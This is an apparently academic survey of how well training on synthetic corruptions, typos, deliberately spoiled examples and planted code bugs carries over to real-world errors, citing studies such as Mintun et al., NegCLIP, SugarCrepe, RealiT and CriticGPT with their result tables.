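Mintun and colleagues trained networks on small images, augmented with 512 combinations of nine simple operations such as shifting an image or changing its colours. Networks usually made fewer mistakes on a corruption when their augmentations were closer to it. The rank correlation between this distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 standard corruptions, but not for brightness.

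Overlaying several shifted copies of a picture produces something that looks like motion blur, even though motion blur was not one of the nine operations. A researcher can therefore exclude every test corruption from training and still train on a near copy of one. AugMix, one of the two methods that Hendrycks and colleagues combined, overlays altered copies in this way, which may have contributed to their gain on real blurry photographs. Mintun and colleagues suggest that such similarity could also explain why Hendrycks's group and Taori's reached different conclusions about natural images, but did not test this on natural images.

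To test how far the gains depended on similarity, they wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, including sparkles, checkerboards and wave patterns. They set the severity so that a standard network had about the same error rate on both sets, 58.1% on the old and 57.7% on the new. The table shows how many percentage points each augmentation method took off the error rate.

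| Method | ImageNet-C | New corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment (a learned choice of common image operations) | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise added to square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix looked equally good on the old benchmark, but Patch Gaussian lost most of its advantage on the new one. It adds only one kind of noise, while AugMix combines many operations and so is more likely to resemble an unfamiliar corruption. Even the best method, DeepAugment with AugMix, cut errors by 31 points on one wave-like noise but by only about 2 on a version of the sparkles.

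Laugros and colleagues measured overlap through training. They trained one network on corruption a, another on corruption b and a third on clean images only, then compared how much of its clean accuracy each one kept on corrupted images:

overlap(a, b) = ½ × (gain on b from training on a ÷ gain on b from training on b + gain on a from training on b ÷ gain on a from training on a)

The overlap score measures how much training on one corruption protects against another, with negative values set to zero. If training on noise gives half the protection against blur that training on blur gives, and the reverse also holds, the overlap is 0.5. Because the score measures transfer, it cannot explain transfer. Mintun and colleagues computed their distance without training on the augmentations, so it is a real prediction.

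The overlap score is useful for choosing tests. Laugros and colleagues used it to sort 40 corruptions into six groups, which roughly correspond to types such as blurs, colour changes and fine-grained noise. They then drew three corruptions from each group and measured how well robustness to them correlated with robustness on five sets of natural images. The correlation averaged 0.748, compared with 0.702 for ImageNet-C. Drawing from more groups raised the correlation even when the number of corruptions stayed at six, from an average of 0.668 with two groups to 0.716 with one corruption from each of the six groups.

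The improvement did not extend to ImageNetV2, where ImageNet-C had the higher correlation (0.857 against 0.785). All of these correlations are much higher than those Taori and colleagues reported, but they come from only 21 models and use each model's raw drop in accuracy, without adjusting for how accurate it was to begin with.

### When nobody can list the errors

Developers rarely know every way real input will go wrong, but they can train on a wide range of alterations. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise, which scatters bright and dark pixels over an image. Errors on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost none of it. They also found that adding many irrelevant alterations did little harm if a relevant one was present. A developer can therefore include many kinds of noise without knowing which will matter.

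Training on many kinds of noise can reduce performance on clean inputs more in translation. Belinkov and Bisk trained a French system on scrambled words, neighbouring-key typos and natural errors together. It handled all three, but its score on clean text fell from 42.5 to 37.0. Training on many kinds of noise also doesn't guarantee that a model will handle the kinds left out. Mintun and colleagues recommend holding back entire kinds of corruption for testing, chosen to be unlike those in training, just as researchers hold back images.

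Another response is to collect some real errors and copy their statistics. In *Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer*, Kuznetsov and Urdiales (2021) did this for the search engine of HubSpot, a software company. They found 195,000 likely typos by looking for users who retyped a query with one small change. From these they worked out which letters people confuse, where in a query errors fall and how common each type of error is. They trained one spelling corrector on artificial typos with these statistics and an identical one on typos placed uniformly at random.

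The first corrected 56.84% of the real search typos and the second 43.70%. Both used the same four operations, so the gain came from matching how often and where each error occurs. The gain was partly due to testing on the same typos that had supplied the statistics. On three outside collections of misspellings, the gain from realistic typos was between 2 and 4 points.

Training on errors from one source can sometimes prepare a model for errors from another. *Empirical Error Modeling Improves Robustness of Noisy Neural Sequence Labeling* (2021) describes an error generator that was trained on the mistakes of text-recognition software but also helped with errors made by people, perhaps because people and the software confuse similar things.

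A seemingly complete list of text-editing operations can still miss real errors if it doesn't reproduce how they arise. Japanese typists usually enter the sound of a word in Roman letters, and software converts it into Japanese characters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) gives the example of "sanka" (participation). If someone swaps two letters and types "sanak", the software produces a meaningless string with different characters. A program that swaps characters in the finished text would never generate that string. Across eleven language models, keystroke errors of this kind consistently lowered accuracy, while choosing the wrong word with the same sound had little effect. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem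 in Korean, where typing errors occur among the letters inside a syllable block and programs that edit whole blocks miss them.

### Typing errors and language models

Newer models cope with many typing errors without any special training. Peters and Martins estimated how much English-to-German translation would suffer if two letters were swapped in every English word. On COMET, a learned score of translation quality, a small conventional system would lose about 74 points and GPT-3.5 would lose about 4. Web text contains many real typos, so large models may have already learned from natural errors.

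That leaves less for artificial noise to add, and a correction step can do harm. Peters and Martins put a spelling corrector in front of the translation systems. When at least half the words had artificial errors, the corrector raised the small system's score by more than 40 points. On the Reddit posts, it lowered every system's score by about a point or more, because there were few errors to fix and the corrector introduced its own.

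Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared artificial and natural typos in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. They gave Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, questions containing random letter errors, errors from a program that simulates typing on a particular keyboard, or real edits from Wikipedia. The model's accuracy on mathematics problems was as follows:

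| Typo rate | Random errors | Simulated typing | Wikipedia edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9 | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| 40% | 26.0 | 42.7 | 36.2 |
| 70% | 12.0 | 38.8 | 16.4 |

Simulated typing was a good substitute for real edits at the lowest rate, where random errors were too harsh, but it was far too mild at the highest rate. Zhao and colleagues say its effect generally falls between those of the other two, but across five tasks and three rates, the model scored highest on simulated typing in 12 of 15 comparisons. The Wikipedia edits include some changes of meaning, which may explain part of the gap. In most languages, human judges had found the simulated typos more natural than the random ones, so errors that look natural to people can still affect a model differently from real ones.

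Zhao and colleagues did not train models on typos, but in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) trained on questions that a language model had rewritten to resemble casual speech. Light training did not improve Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on such questions (57.2% before, 56.5% after). Stronger training raised it to 58.3% but lowered accuracy on clean questions from 60.9% to 58.0%. The training and test questions came from the same generator, so a mismatch between them cannot explain the failure.

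Extra reasoning helped more with typing errors than with casual speech. When Hu and colleagues replaced letters at random in arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B lost 7.3 points with its reasoning mode off and nothing measurable with it on. Casual speech lowered its score by 6.4 points without reasoning and 5.5 points with it. The test covered one small model and 164 problems.

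## What do models learn from deliberately spoiled examples?

Ordinary data augmentation alters an example but keeps its original label. A blurred photograph of a dog is still labeled a dog, and a misspelled German sentence keeps its English translation. In negative data augmentation, the developer instead damages an example until it is no longer valid, for instance by cutting a photograph into pieces and shuffling them, and then trains the model to avoid or reject the result.

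Training on deliberately spoiled examples is meant to teach a model whatever the damage destroyed, such as how the parts of an object fit together, so that it makes fewer mistakes of its own. This has worked modestly for image generators and classifiers. Models that match images with captions mostly learned to recognise altered captions, which is less useful.

### Showing an image generator what to avoid

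Sinha, Ayush and colleagues (2021), in *Negative Data Augmentation*, worked out the theory for generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains two networks against each other: a generator produces images, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real photographs. Sinha and colleagues also gave the discriminator spoiled photographs and labelled them as fakes, along with the generator's output. The discriminator D tries to maximise the following quantity, and the generator tries to minimise it:

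average of log D(x) over real images
+ λ × average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated images
+ (1 − λ) × average of log(1 − D(x)) over spoiled images

Here D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that image x is real, and λ is the share of fakes that come from the generator. Setting λ to 1 gives an ordinary GAN.

Sinha and colleagues proved that the extra fakes don't change what the generator ideally learns, which is the true distribution of real images. The proof assumes unlimited data, flexible enough networks, and no spoiled images among the real ones. Let p(x) be how common an image is among real photographs and q(x) how common it is in the generator's output. Because no real image is also a spoiled one, the discriminator's best estimate for a real image depends only on the ratio of p(x) to q(x). The generator does best when it produces only images that could occur among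 real photographs and this ratio is the same for all of them. Since p and q must each add up to 1, that means q = p.

The result can fail if the spoiled images overlap with real ones. Suppose half of all real photographs are close-ups, and a faulty spoiling process produces only realistic close-ups. With λ at 0.5, half the fakes come from the spoiling process and half from the generator. If the generator produces all the other kinds of pictures but no close-ups, the combined fakes match the real photographs exactly, so the optimal generator would leave out the close-ups that make up half of real photographs.

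The theorem guarantees only that valid spoiled examples do no harm in the ideal case. They can help when data are limited, because many generators then fit the data about equally well and the spoiled examples rule some of them out. For example, a GAN trained on pictures of exactly six dots produced pictures with anything from two to eight. After training with pictures of four, five and seven dots as spoiled examples, it produced only pictures of six. It also stopped producing two, three and eight dots, which were not among the spoiled examples, so the correction may have generalized a little, though those counts were probably rare to begin with.

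For photographs, the researchers used BigGAN, an existing GAN, with CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. They scored the output by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when the two are more alike. BigGAN scored 18.64 without augmentation. The table shows its scores when they added altered photographs to the real images, as in ordinary augmentation, and when they added them to the fakes.

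| Alteration | Added to the real images | Added to the fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Quarters of the photograph shuffled (jigsaw) | 98.09 | 12.61 |
| Halves of two photographs joined | 108.69 | 13.97 |
| Random crop | 20.02 | 15.05 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.41 | 18.72 |
| Horizontal flip | 16.65 | 124.32 |

FID measures the generator's ordinary output, so the fall from 18.64 to 12.61 means that training on deliberately added flaws reduced natural ones. The gains were smaller on other datasets. On photographs of faces, jigsaw images improved FID only from 38.14 to 37.24.

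Flipping did badly as a negative because a mirror image is as realistic as the original, which breaks the theorem's assumption. Noise satisfies the assumption but made no difference. Sinha and colleagues argue that useful spoiled examples must be close to real ones without being real. A jigsaw image keeps the texture of a photograph but destroys its layout, which image networks tend to neglect. Before the new training, BigGAN's discriminator gave a photograph and its shuffled version similar scores. Afterward, it scored the intact one clearly higher. Cropping fits this explanation less well, because it worked as a negative even though a cropped photograph usually still looks realistic.

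The same group also adapted the method to contrastive learning, in which a network learns to represent each image as a list of numbers without using labels. The objective to maximise is the average of

log [ (n + m) g(x, z) ÷ ( g(x, z) + sum of g(x, other images) + sum of g(x, spoiled images) ) ]

The function g scores how well a representation matches image x, and z is the correct representation. The sums cover the representations of n − 1 other images and m spoiled ones. To raise the result, the network must score z above all of these. Sinha and colleagues proved that the best solution keeps the representations of real and spoiled images entirely apart.

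They then trained a simple classifier on the representations. Accuracy rose from 91.20% to 92.26% on CIFAR-10, and from 69.41% to 70.01% on 100 classes from ImageNet. These are the best results from five spoiling methods, and the best method was different for each dataset.

### Shuffled patches in image classifiers

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, applied the idea to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small square patches. One such model classified 84.1% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. When the researchers cut each photograph into squares 32 pixels wide and shuffled them, the model still classified 57.8% correctly, although the shuffled images are hard for a person to recognise.

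Part of this tolerance arose because the squares lined up with the model's 16-pixel patches. With 24-pixel squares, which do not line up, accuracy fell to 32.9%. A comparable convolutional network, which doesn't split the image into separate patches, reached 9.2%.

The model must therefore have been using cues that survive shuffling. To test how reliable these cues are, Qin and colleagues trained a model only on shuffled photographs. It scored 79.1% on intact photographs, 5 points below the ordinary model, but fell 17 points below it on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys and other renditions. Models trained on altered patches also relied more on texture, which helps less in recognizing a cartoon or a sculpture.

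To discourage reliance on these cues, the researchers added a penalty to the usual training loss:

total loss = classification loss on normal images + λ × penalty on spoiled images

In this formula, λ sets the weight of the penalty. One version of the penalty is lowest when the model spreads its prediction for a spoiled image evenly over all the classes. Another, the L2 loss, is lowest when the predictions for a photograph and its spoiled copy are as far apart as possible.

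The table gives accuracy before and after adding the L2 loss. The first three rows use photographs with randomly rotated patches, and the last uses shuffled patches. RandAugment, like AugMix, is an ordinary augmentation method built from simple image operations.

| Training | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other augmentation | 77.6 → 77.8 | 50.8 → 51.6 | 6.7 → 6.7 | 20.3 → 21.0 |
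| RandAugment | 79.1 → 79.1 | 55.2 → 56.7 | 7.2 → 7.9 | 23.0 → 23.8 |
| AugMix | 78.8 → 79.0 | 57.8 → 58.8 | 7.7 → 8.3 | 24.9 → 26.0 |
| RandAugment, about ten times more initial training images | 84.4 → 84.5 | 67.2 → 68.0 | 28.7 → 29.7 | 38.7 → 39.6 |

Only the last two columns are relevant to natural change, since the corruptions in ImageNet-C are artificial. The gains on ImageNet-A are weak evidence because Taori and colleagues found that scores on that set rise very steeply with ordinary accuracy, so an extra tenth of a point of ordinary accuracy could account for most of the improvement.

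The gains on ImageNet-R are more convincing, since they are much larger than the gains in ordinary accuracy and appear in every row.

The gains are still small, given how thoroughly the models learned the synthetic task. After training, their accuracy on the altered photographs fell almost to the level of guessing, as intended, but they improved by only about one point on real renditions. The models also kept most of their reliance on texture. On pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, they named the texture 66.5% of the time, down from 71.7% before training.

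### Altered captions

CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches an image, often gives similar scores to "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to how CLIP was trained. CLIP learned to pick the right caption for an image from a batch of unrelated ones, which it can usually do by matching the objects mentioned and ignoring word order.

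They therefore trained a version called NegCLIP with harder alternatives. For each caption, a program made a false one by swapping two nouns, adjectives, adverbs, verbs or phrases. They also added similar-looking images to each batch, so any improvement comes from the two changes together.

Further training with the harder alternatives raised CLIP's average accuracy on a test of relations between objects from 59% to 80%. Guessing would give 50%, and a control model given the same training without the harder alternatives reached 64%. On a test of choosing the original caption over four scrambled versions, CLIP's accuracy rose from 46% to 86%.

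The average hides large differences between relations. Accuracy on "to the left of" and "to the right of" stayed at 50%. These two make up nearly two thirds of the test cases, but the average gives every relation equal weight. Accuracy on "wearing" went from 47% to 99%, and on "in front of" from 54% to 75%, while accuracy on "behind" fell from 56% to 29%.

A model that had learned to compare the caption with the picture should not do much worse than chance on "behind". NegCLIP may instead have learned which sentences people tend to write. People don't write that a shirt is wearing a man, so a model can reject that caption without looking at the image. The wording gives no such clue for left and right. The control model shows a similar pattern, with 88% on "wearing" and 34% on "behind", so much of this may come from training on human captions alone.

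In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether such clues could be enough. They gave the captions from several benchmarks to two models that never see the image, one that rates a sentence's plausibility and one that rates its grammar. On nine of ten tasks, a text-only model beat the best of 17 versions of CLIP. The program-made captions included "Olives and grape inside a plate" and "Books the looking at people are".

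The researchers then built a new test, for which ChatGPT wrote fluent, sensible false captions and people checked that each one was false for its image. They dropped examples until the true caption scored higher on plausibility and grammar no more often than the false one did. The text-only models now scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

The table compares CLIP after further training on ordinary captions with CLIP after further training on both ordinary and altered captions. The new test excludes captions containing "no" or "not", because those words alone would reveal which caption was false. The last row instead uses new captions that mention something absent from the picture.

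| Alteration used in training | Old test, same kind of alteration | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A word replaced | 77.1 → 94.5 | 84.8 → 88.3 |
| Two words swapped | 68.8 → 94.5 | 70.8 → 76.2 |
| "No" or "not" inserted | 61.2 → 99.5 | 85.6 → 85.8 |

Training on swapped words raised scores by about 26 points on the old test and 5 on the new one. The model trained on negated captions scored almost perfectly on other negated captions but did not improve on anything else, as would happen if it had learned to reject any caption containing "no" or "not".

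Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the models had learned artefacts. That is probably the main reason the gain shrank, but the new captions also come from a different program, so some of the loss may be due to other differences in how the two programs alter sentences. Either way, the training prepared the models mainly for the captions that one program writes. The remaining 5 points may be real progress, though the false captions in the new test are synthetic too.

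### Rejecting harmless changes

Altered captions can also teach a model to reject true statements. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, added a third caption to each test case, which reworded the original without changing its meaning. For example, the original "cutting board next to pan" was paired with the false caption "cutting board far from pan" and the rewording "cutting board near pan". A model passed only if it scored both true captions above the false one.

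These are the results for replaced words. DAC-LLM is an earlier version of CLIP, trained on altered captions and on longer descriptions written by a language model.

| Model | Original beats false caption | Original and rewording both beat it |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| CLIP trained on altered captions by Kamath and colleagues | 73.9 | 55.7 |
| The same, with harmless rewordings added | 69.0 | 58.0 |
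| Guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| People | 97 | 97 |

Scores fall in the last column partly because the task is harder, even for a model that guesses, so the comparison between models is more informative. DAC-LLM led CLIP by 26 points on the usual test but by only 2 on the stricter one. On average, DAC-LLM scored harmless rewordings slightly lower (0.131) than false captions (0.134), and it scored the original captions much lower than CLIP did (0.160 against 0.234).

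Kamath and colleagues trace this to the training data. Every small change the model saw in training made the caption false. It could therefore minimise its loss by detecting that someone had changed a caption, without learning which changes matter. A model trained only on harmless rewordings had the opposite problem and did poorly at rejecting false captions.

Training on both kinds of change helped only partly. The model ranked the false caption between the two true ones in 16.9% of cases, down from 21.0%. Training on harmless replacements did not teach the model to accept harmless changes of word order, or vice versa. Looser paraphrases didn't help, because they differed too much from the original to give the model practice in judging small changes.

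Researchers still use swapped captions both to assess models and to improve them, as *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) does with CLIP.

Training a chatbot to reject bad replies can have similarly narrow effects. *PNEG* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) trained models to choose the right reply in a conversation from several candidates. GPT-3, a large language model, wrote misleading replies that stayed on topic but did not fit the conversation. Training on these raised one model's accuracy from 67.4% to 93.7% when the wrong candidates were misleading replies written by people. The training transferred from one source of synthetic failure to another, helped by GPT-3 having seen examples of the human-written replies. When the wrong candidates were random replies from other conversations, the same model's accuracy hardly changed (86.5% before, 86.7%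 after), and another model's fell from 89.3% to 87.3%.

### Artificial defects and real ones

Negative examples are especially attractive for anomaly detection, where a model has to flag anything unusual, such as a cracked part on a production line. Developers often have thousands of pictures of normal items and few or none of defective ones, so they damage the normal pictures and train a detector on the results.

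*Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter* (Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu, 2022) examined when training on deliberately spoiled examples works, using three kinds of detector on 420 tasks. In 60 of the tasks, the test anomalies were artificial, so the researchers could control how closely they resembled the training anomalies. One detector was a network that learned to restore the original picture from a damaged copy. Its anomaly score is the difference between its input and its output.

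The table gives its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random anomaly above a random normal picture. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

| Damage used in training | Test: patch erased | Test: picture flipped | Test: colours inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch erased | 0.974 | 0.593 | 0.654 |
| Picture flipped | 0.771 | 0.865 | 0.772 |
| Colours inverted | 0.746 | 0.663 | 0.970 |

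This detector's anomaly score depends on how much its output differs from its input, which explains the pattern. It leaves a normal picture nearly unchanged, but repairs the kinds of damage it was trained on, so the score for those is high. It may copy unfamiliar damage, in which case the score stays low.

Training on artificial anomalies of the right type but the wrong size could be worse than training on none. When the test anomalies had erased patches averaging about a fifth of the picture's width, training on small patches improved the detector. Training on patches at least 60% of the width made it worse than the same network trained without any damaged pictures.

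The other 360 tasks used unaltered pictures, and the detector learned one class as normal and had to flag another as anomalous. Rotation and flipping worked best on average, and sometimes the reason is obvious. When the digit 6 was normal and 9 was the anomaly, training on rotated pictures raised AUROC from 0.549 to 0.903, because a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9.

An average improvement can hide new failures. In one task, aeroplanes were normal and every other class was an anomaly. Training on rotated aeroplanes made a detector better at flagging birds, frogs and deer but worse at flagging cars and trucks, which had been easier to detect before. Sinha and colleagues also got uneven results when they used their GAN's discriminator to detect anomalies. Jigsaw training raised the average AUROC over five unfamiliar datasets from 0.57 to 0.63, but AUROC on photographs of house numbers fell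 from 0.75 to 0.61.

Yoo and colleagues cite an earlier study that supports this with industrial photographs of real defects, including scratched wood and cracked glass. A detector trained on pictures with a small piece cut out and pasted elsewhere reached an average AUROC of 0.909, compared with 0.731 for one trained on rotated pictures. A misplaced piece resembles a scratch more than a rotated object does.

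A developer who has no real anomalies cannot easily check which artificial ones resemble them. According to *Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023), the choice of alteration and its settings determines whether detection succeeds at all. One way to make this choice is to use unlabelled data that contain some real anomalies. *DSV* (2023) uses such data to estimate how well each artificial anomaly matches the real ones, and its choices led to better detection than a range of other selection methods on 21 real-world tasks.

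Published results may make the problem look easier than it is. *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) examined ten recent methods for finding anomalies in networks of connected items. Their performance depended heavily on the training task and its settings, which many studies had chosen using labelled anomalies. A developer with only normal data cannot do this and can expect lower accuracy than those studies report.

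## Do systems trained on planted bugs find and fix real ones?

Developers of automatic bug detectors have millions of working functions but few labelled buggy ones, so they plant bugs in working code. Models trained this way do get better at real bugs, but by much less than their scores on planted bugs suggest. Adding even a small number of real bugs to the training data often helps a lot.

### Rare bugs and unfamiliar bugs

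In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, Jingxuan He and two colleagues at ETH Zurich studied detectors that did well on planted bugs but raised mostly false alarms in real software. Bugs are much rarer in real code than in the tests, and they look different. The researchers measured the effects of these two differences separately.

They used two scores. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of bugs that the detector finds. Suppose that a share p of all functions have bugs, and that the detector flags a share r of the buggy functions and a share f of the sound ones. Then recall is r, and

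precision = p × r ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

In the earlier example, r = 90%, f = 10% and one function in a hundred has a bug. Among 10,000 functions, the detector finds 90 of the 100 bugs but also flags 990 of the 9,900 sound functions, so its precision is about 8%. If half of all functions had bugs, its precision would be 90%. He et al. cite an estimate of 2,000 correct programs for every buggy one, and at that ratio precision would be about 0.4%. Recall is 90% in all three cases because it doesn't depend on how rare bugs are. If recall falls, the bugs themselves must be harder for the detector to recognise.

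Researchers trained CuBERT, a language model for code, to detect variable misuse, in which a programmer uses one variable where another belongs. It was almost perfect on a test set where half the functions had planted bugs. The researchers then replaced the planted bugs with real ones from GitHub and kept the proportions the same. Precision fell by only 7 points, but recall fell by 56. When they added much more correct code to imitate real software, precision dropped to 3%. The detector missed most real bugs because they were unlike the planted ones, and nearly all its alarms were false because real bugs are rare.

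### Planted bugs first, real bugs second

To fix this, they trained in two phases. For variable misuse, the first phase used about 147,000 functions with planted bugs and as many without. The second used only 626 real bugs, mixed with about 119,000 bug-free functions. The table shows results for variable misuse and for wrong operators, such as "not equal" in place of "equal", on test sets where real bugs are roughly as rare as they are naturally.

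| Training | Misuse: precision | Misuse: recall | Operators: precision | Operators: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs in half the functions | 3.4 | 35.4 | 9.7 | 49.1 |
| The same, then rare planted bugs | 35.6 | 6.3 | 26.9 | 5.9 |
| Rare real bugs only | 0 | 0 | 47.7 | 25.9 |
| Planted and real bugs in a single phase | 5.7 | 24.1 | 13.0 | 41.6 |
| Planted bugs, then rare real bugs | 64.8 | 13.7 | 52.3 | 44.0 |

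The second row shows the effect of rarity alone, because its second phase has the natural proportion of bugs but all of them are planted. The detector reported fewer bugs, which raised its precision but eliminated most of its recall. The last row differs from the second only in having real bugs in the second phase, and its precision and recall are both much higher. For wrong operators, recall rose from 5.9% to 44.0%. Since bugs are equally rare in both rows, this gain comes from the bugs being real.

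For variable misuse, the detector trained only on planted bugs found 119 of the 336 bugs in the test but raised about 3,470 alarms. The two-phase detector found 46 and raised 71 alarms, few enough for a programmer to realistically check. Across all possible alarm thresholds, two-phase training had three to four times the average precision of training on planted bugs alone, so the gain did not come only from a stricter threshold.

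The planted bugs were still necessary. A model trained only on the real misuse bugs labelled every function correct, presumably because 626 examples among 119,000 were too few to learn from.

The group also ran the two-phase detectors on current versions of open-source projects and inspected 100 warnings of each type by hand. For variable misuse, 50 were bugs, 10 were lesser problems such as unused variables, and 40 were false alarms. For wrong operators, 6 were bugs and 80 were matters of style, such as testing for an empty value with the wrong kind of comparison. Programmers often correct these style issues, so they were labeled as real bugs in the training data. Training on real fixes can therefore also teach a model to flag the wrong things, if what programmers fixed differs from what the model's users want to find.

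### More real fixes

Richter and Wehrheim (2022), in *Can we learn from developer mistakes?*, trained in the same order but with far more real data. They trained their model, RealiT, first on up to 100 versions of each function, each with one planted bug, and then on 33,000 real fixes from public projects. They tested it on 2,028 real bugs, each fixable by changing a single name, operator or value.

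| Training | Real bugs located | Planted bugs located | Sound functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier design on real bugs, planted bugs only | 23.8 | 75.1 | 25.3 |
| RealiT, planted bugs only | 30.9 | 84.5 | 33.4 |
| RealiT, real fixes only | 16.1 | 8.6 | 19.3 |
| RealiT, planted bugs, then bugs planted where real ones had been | 32.6 | 85.1 | 27.7 |
| RealiT, planted bugs, then real fixes | 44.2 | 76.0 | 29.5 |

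Training on real fixes raised the share of real bugs the model located from 30.9% to 44.2%, a gain of about 13 points. Richter and Wehrheim describe the result as nearly doubling the number of real bugs located, but they compare 44.2% with the 23.8% located by earlier designs, which had trained on at most five planted bugs per function.

The fourth row helps explain why. Real bugs might occur in unusual kinds of function, and a model might need practice on those functions more than on the bugs. To test this, the researchers took functions that had once contained a real bug, applied the fix and planted an artificial bug instead. Training on these functions gained less than 2 points, so most of the benefit of real fixes came from the mistakes that programmers make and little from the functions that contain them.

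After RealiT was trained on real fixes, its accuracy at locating planted bugs fell from 84.5% to 76.0%. It may have stopped relying on cues that reveal planted bugs but don't help find real ones. A developer who tested only on planted bugs would have rejected this training, even though it was the step that helped most with real bugs.

Planted bugs can replace some real ones. Going from 5 to 100 planted bugs per function helped about as much as adding 3,300 real fixes, but going beyond 100 made the model worse. No number of planted bugs alone worked as well as planted bugs and real fixes together. Adding about 1,000 real fixes was enough for a visible improvement.

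RealiT would be a poor tool for scanning whole projects, because it flagged 29.5% of bug-free functions. If one function in a hundred had a bug, only about 1.5% of RealiT's alarms would correctly locate a bug. It is better suited to cases where a failing test has already shown that there is a bug. Both of its training phases used equal numbers of buggy and bug-free functions, whereas He et al. made bugs rare in their second phase.

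### Planted bugs as an answer key

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Their problem was that an ordinary chatbot answer has no commit history to show where programmers fixed a bug.

After planting a bug in code written by ChatGPT, contractors described it as if they had caught it in a code review. They also ran an existing critic on the altered code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The team did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find. The team twice replaced the critic with a newer one, so some bugs were checked against an early version of CriticGPT. The contractors then compared three model-written critiques with a fourth based on their own description of the bug.

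Researchers tested CriticGPT on planted bugs and on errors that ChatGPT had made in ordinary use. On the natural errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by people 62.8% of the time, and to those from ChatGPT 62.7% of the time. These figures measure preference, not the number of bugs found. CriticGPT reported more imaginary bugs and trivial faults than people did, though fewer than ChatGPT.

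Some of CriticGPT's success came from a search step, in which it drafted 28 critiques and picked one using the reward model's score and the number of problems raised. Without this step, CriticGPT could be less thorough than ChatGPT on natural errors. But ChatGPT had received more training, so the team also gave a version of ChatGPT an amount of training closer to CriticGPT's. Even without the search, CriticGPT found more natural errors than this version and made fewer false claims.

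That comparison does not show that planted bugs were responsible, because CriticGPT had also been trained to write critiques. Critics trained without planted bugs did worse on both planted and real bugs, which is better evidence, although GPT-4 rather than people judged that test.

McAleese and colleagues suspect that the planted bugs helped by making the human ratings, and so the reward model, more reliable. If they are right, planted bugs can be useful even when they don't closely resemble natural ones, because part of their value comes from the rater knowing what the bug is.

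The mismatch between planted and natural bugs still matters. The researchers call their planted bugs "quite different" from a language model's natural errors, and the planted bugs were more severe on average. A reviewer had already caught the natural errors in the test, so the test provides little evidence about errors that people overlook.

In another experiment, the team ran CriticGPT on a large number of ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". Most of these answers were not code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique at hand. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second reviewers rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

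The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% covers answers whether or not there was anything to flag, so the gap does not show that critiques made reviewers four times better at finding problems. If CriticGPT had flagged a quarter of all answers, reviewers using it would have found serious problems in 6% of the total, the same as in an ordinary second review, but they would have reread only a quarter of the answers. The experiment does show that a critic trained mainly on planted bugs in code could find natural errors in other kinds of answer.

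Critiques from an early critic did not significantly help contractors on harder material. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult competition problem was correct, and only one of the two had passed the problem's tests. The researchers had sampled many solutions to get these pairs, and the critic could not spot the errors in the wrong ones.

### Bugs that nobody meant to make

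One way to reduce the mismatch is to let an agent introduce bugs by accident while it adds features. Sonwane and colleagues compared training on these bugs with training on bugs the same agent had planted on purpose.

Their main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects that people have checked are solvable. In the shared first round of training, a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) was trained on about 5,600 worked repairs from existing collections. The table shows how copies of that model scored after training on 1,200 more repairs each, averaged over three runs.

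| Source of the extra repairs | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 49.87% |
| Real code changes, reversed | 50.73% |
| SWE-smith, a collection of bugs made by rules and language models | 50.53% |
| Bugs the agent planted on purpose | 49.87% |
| Bugs the agent caused by accident | 51.93% |

The accidental bugs were the most useful, and the deliberate ones added nothing. But a gain of 2.06 points is only about ten problems out of 500, and an agent may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Based on how many problems each model solved in all three runs and in at least one, this variation alone gives the difference between two models an estimated standard error of about 1.1 points. The gain is therefore close to the limit of what chance could explain, and the 1.2-point lead over reversed code changes is well within it. The estimate leaves out any variation between training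 runs of the same model.

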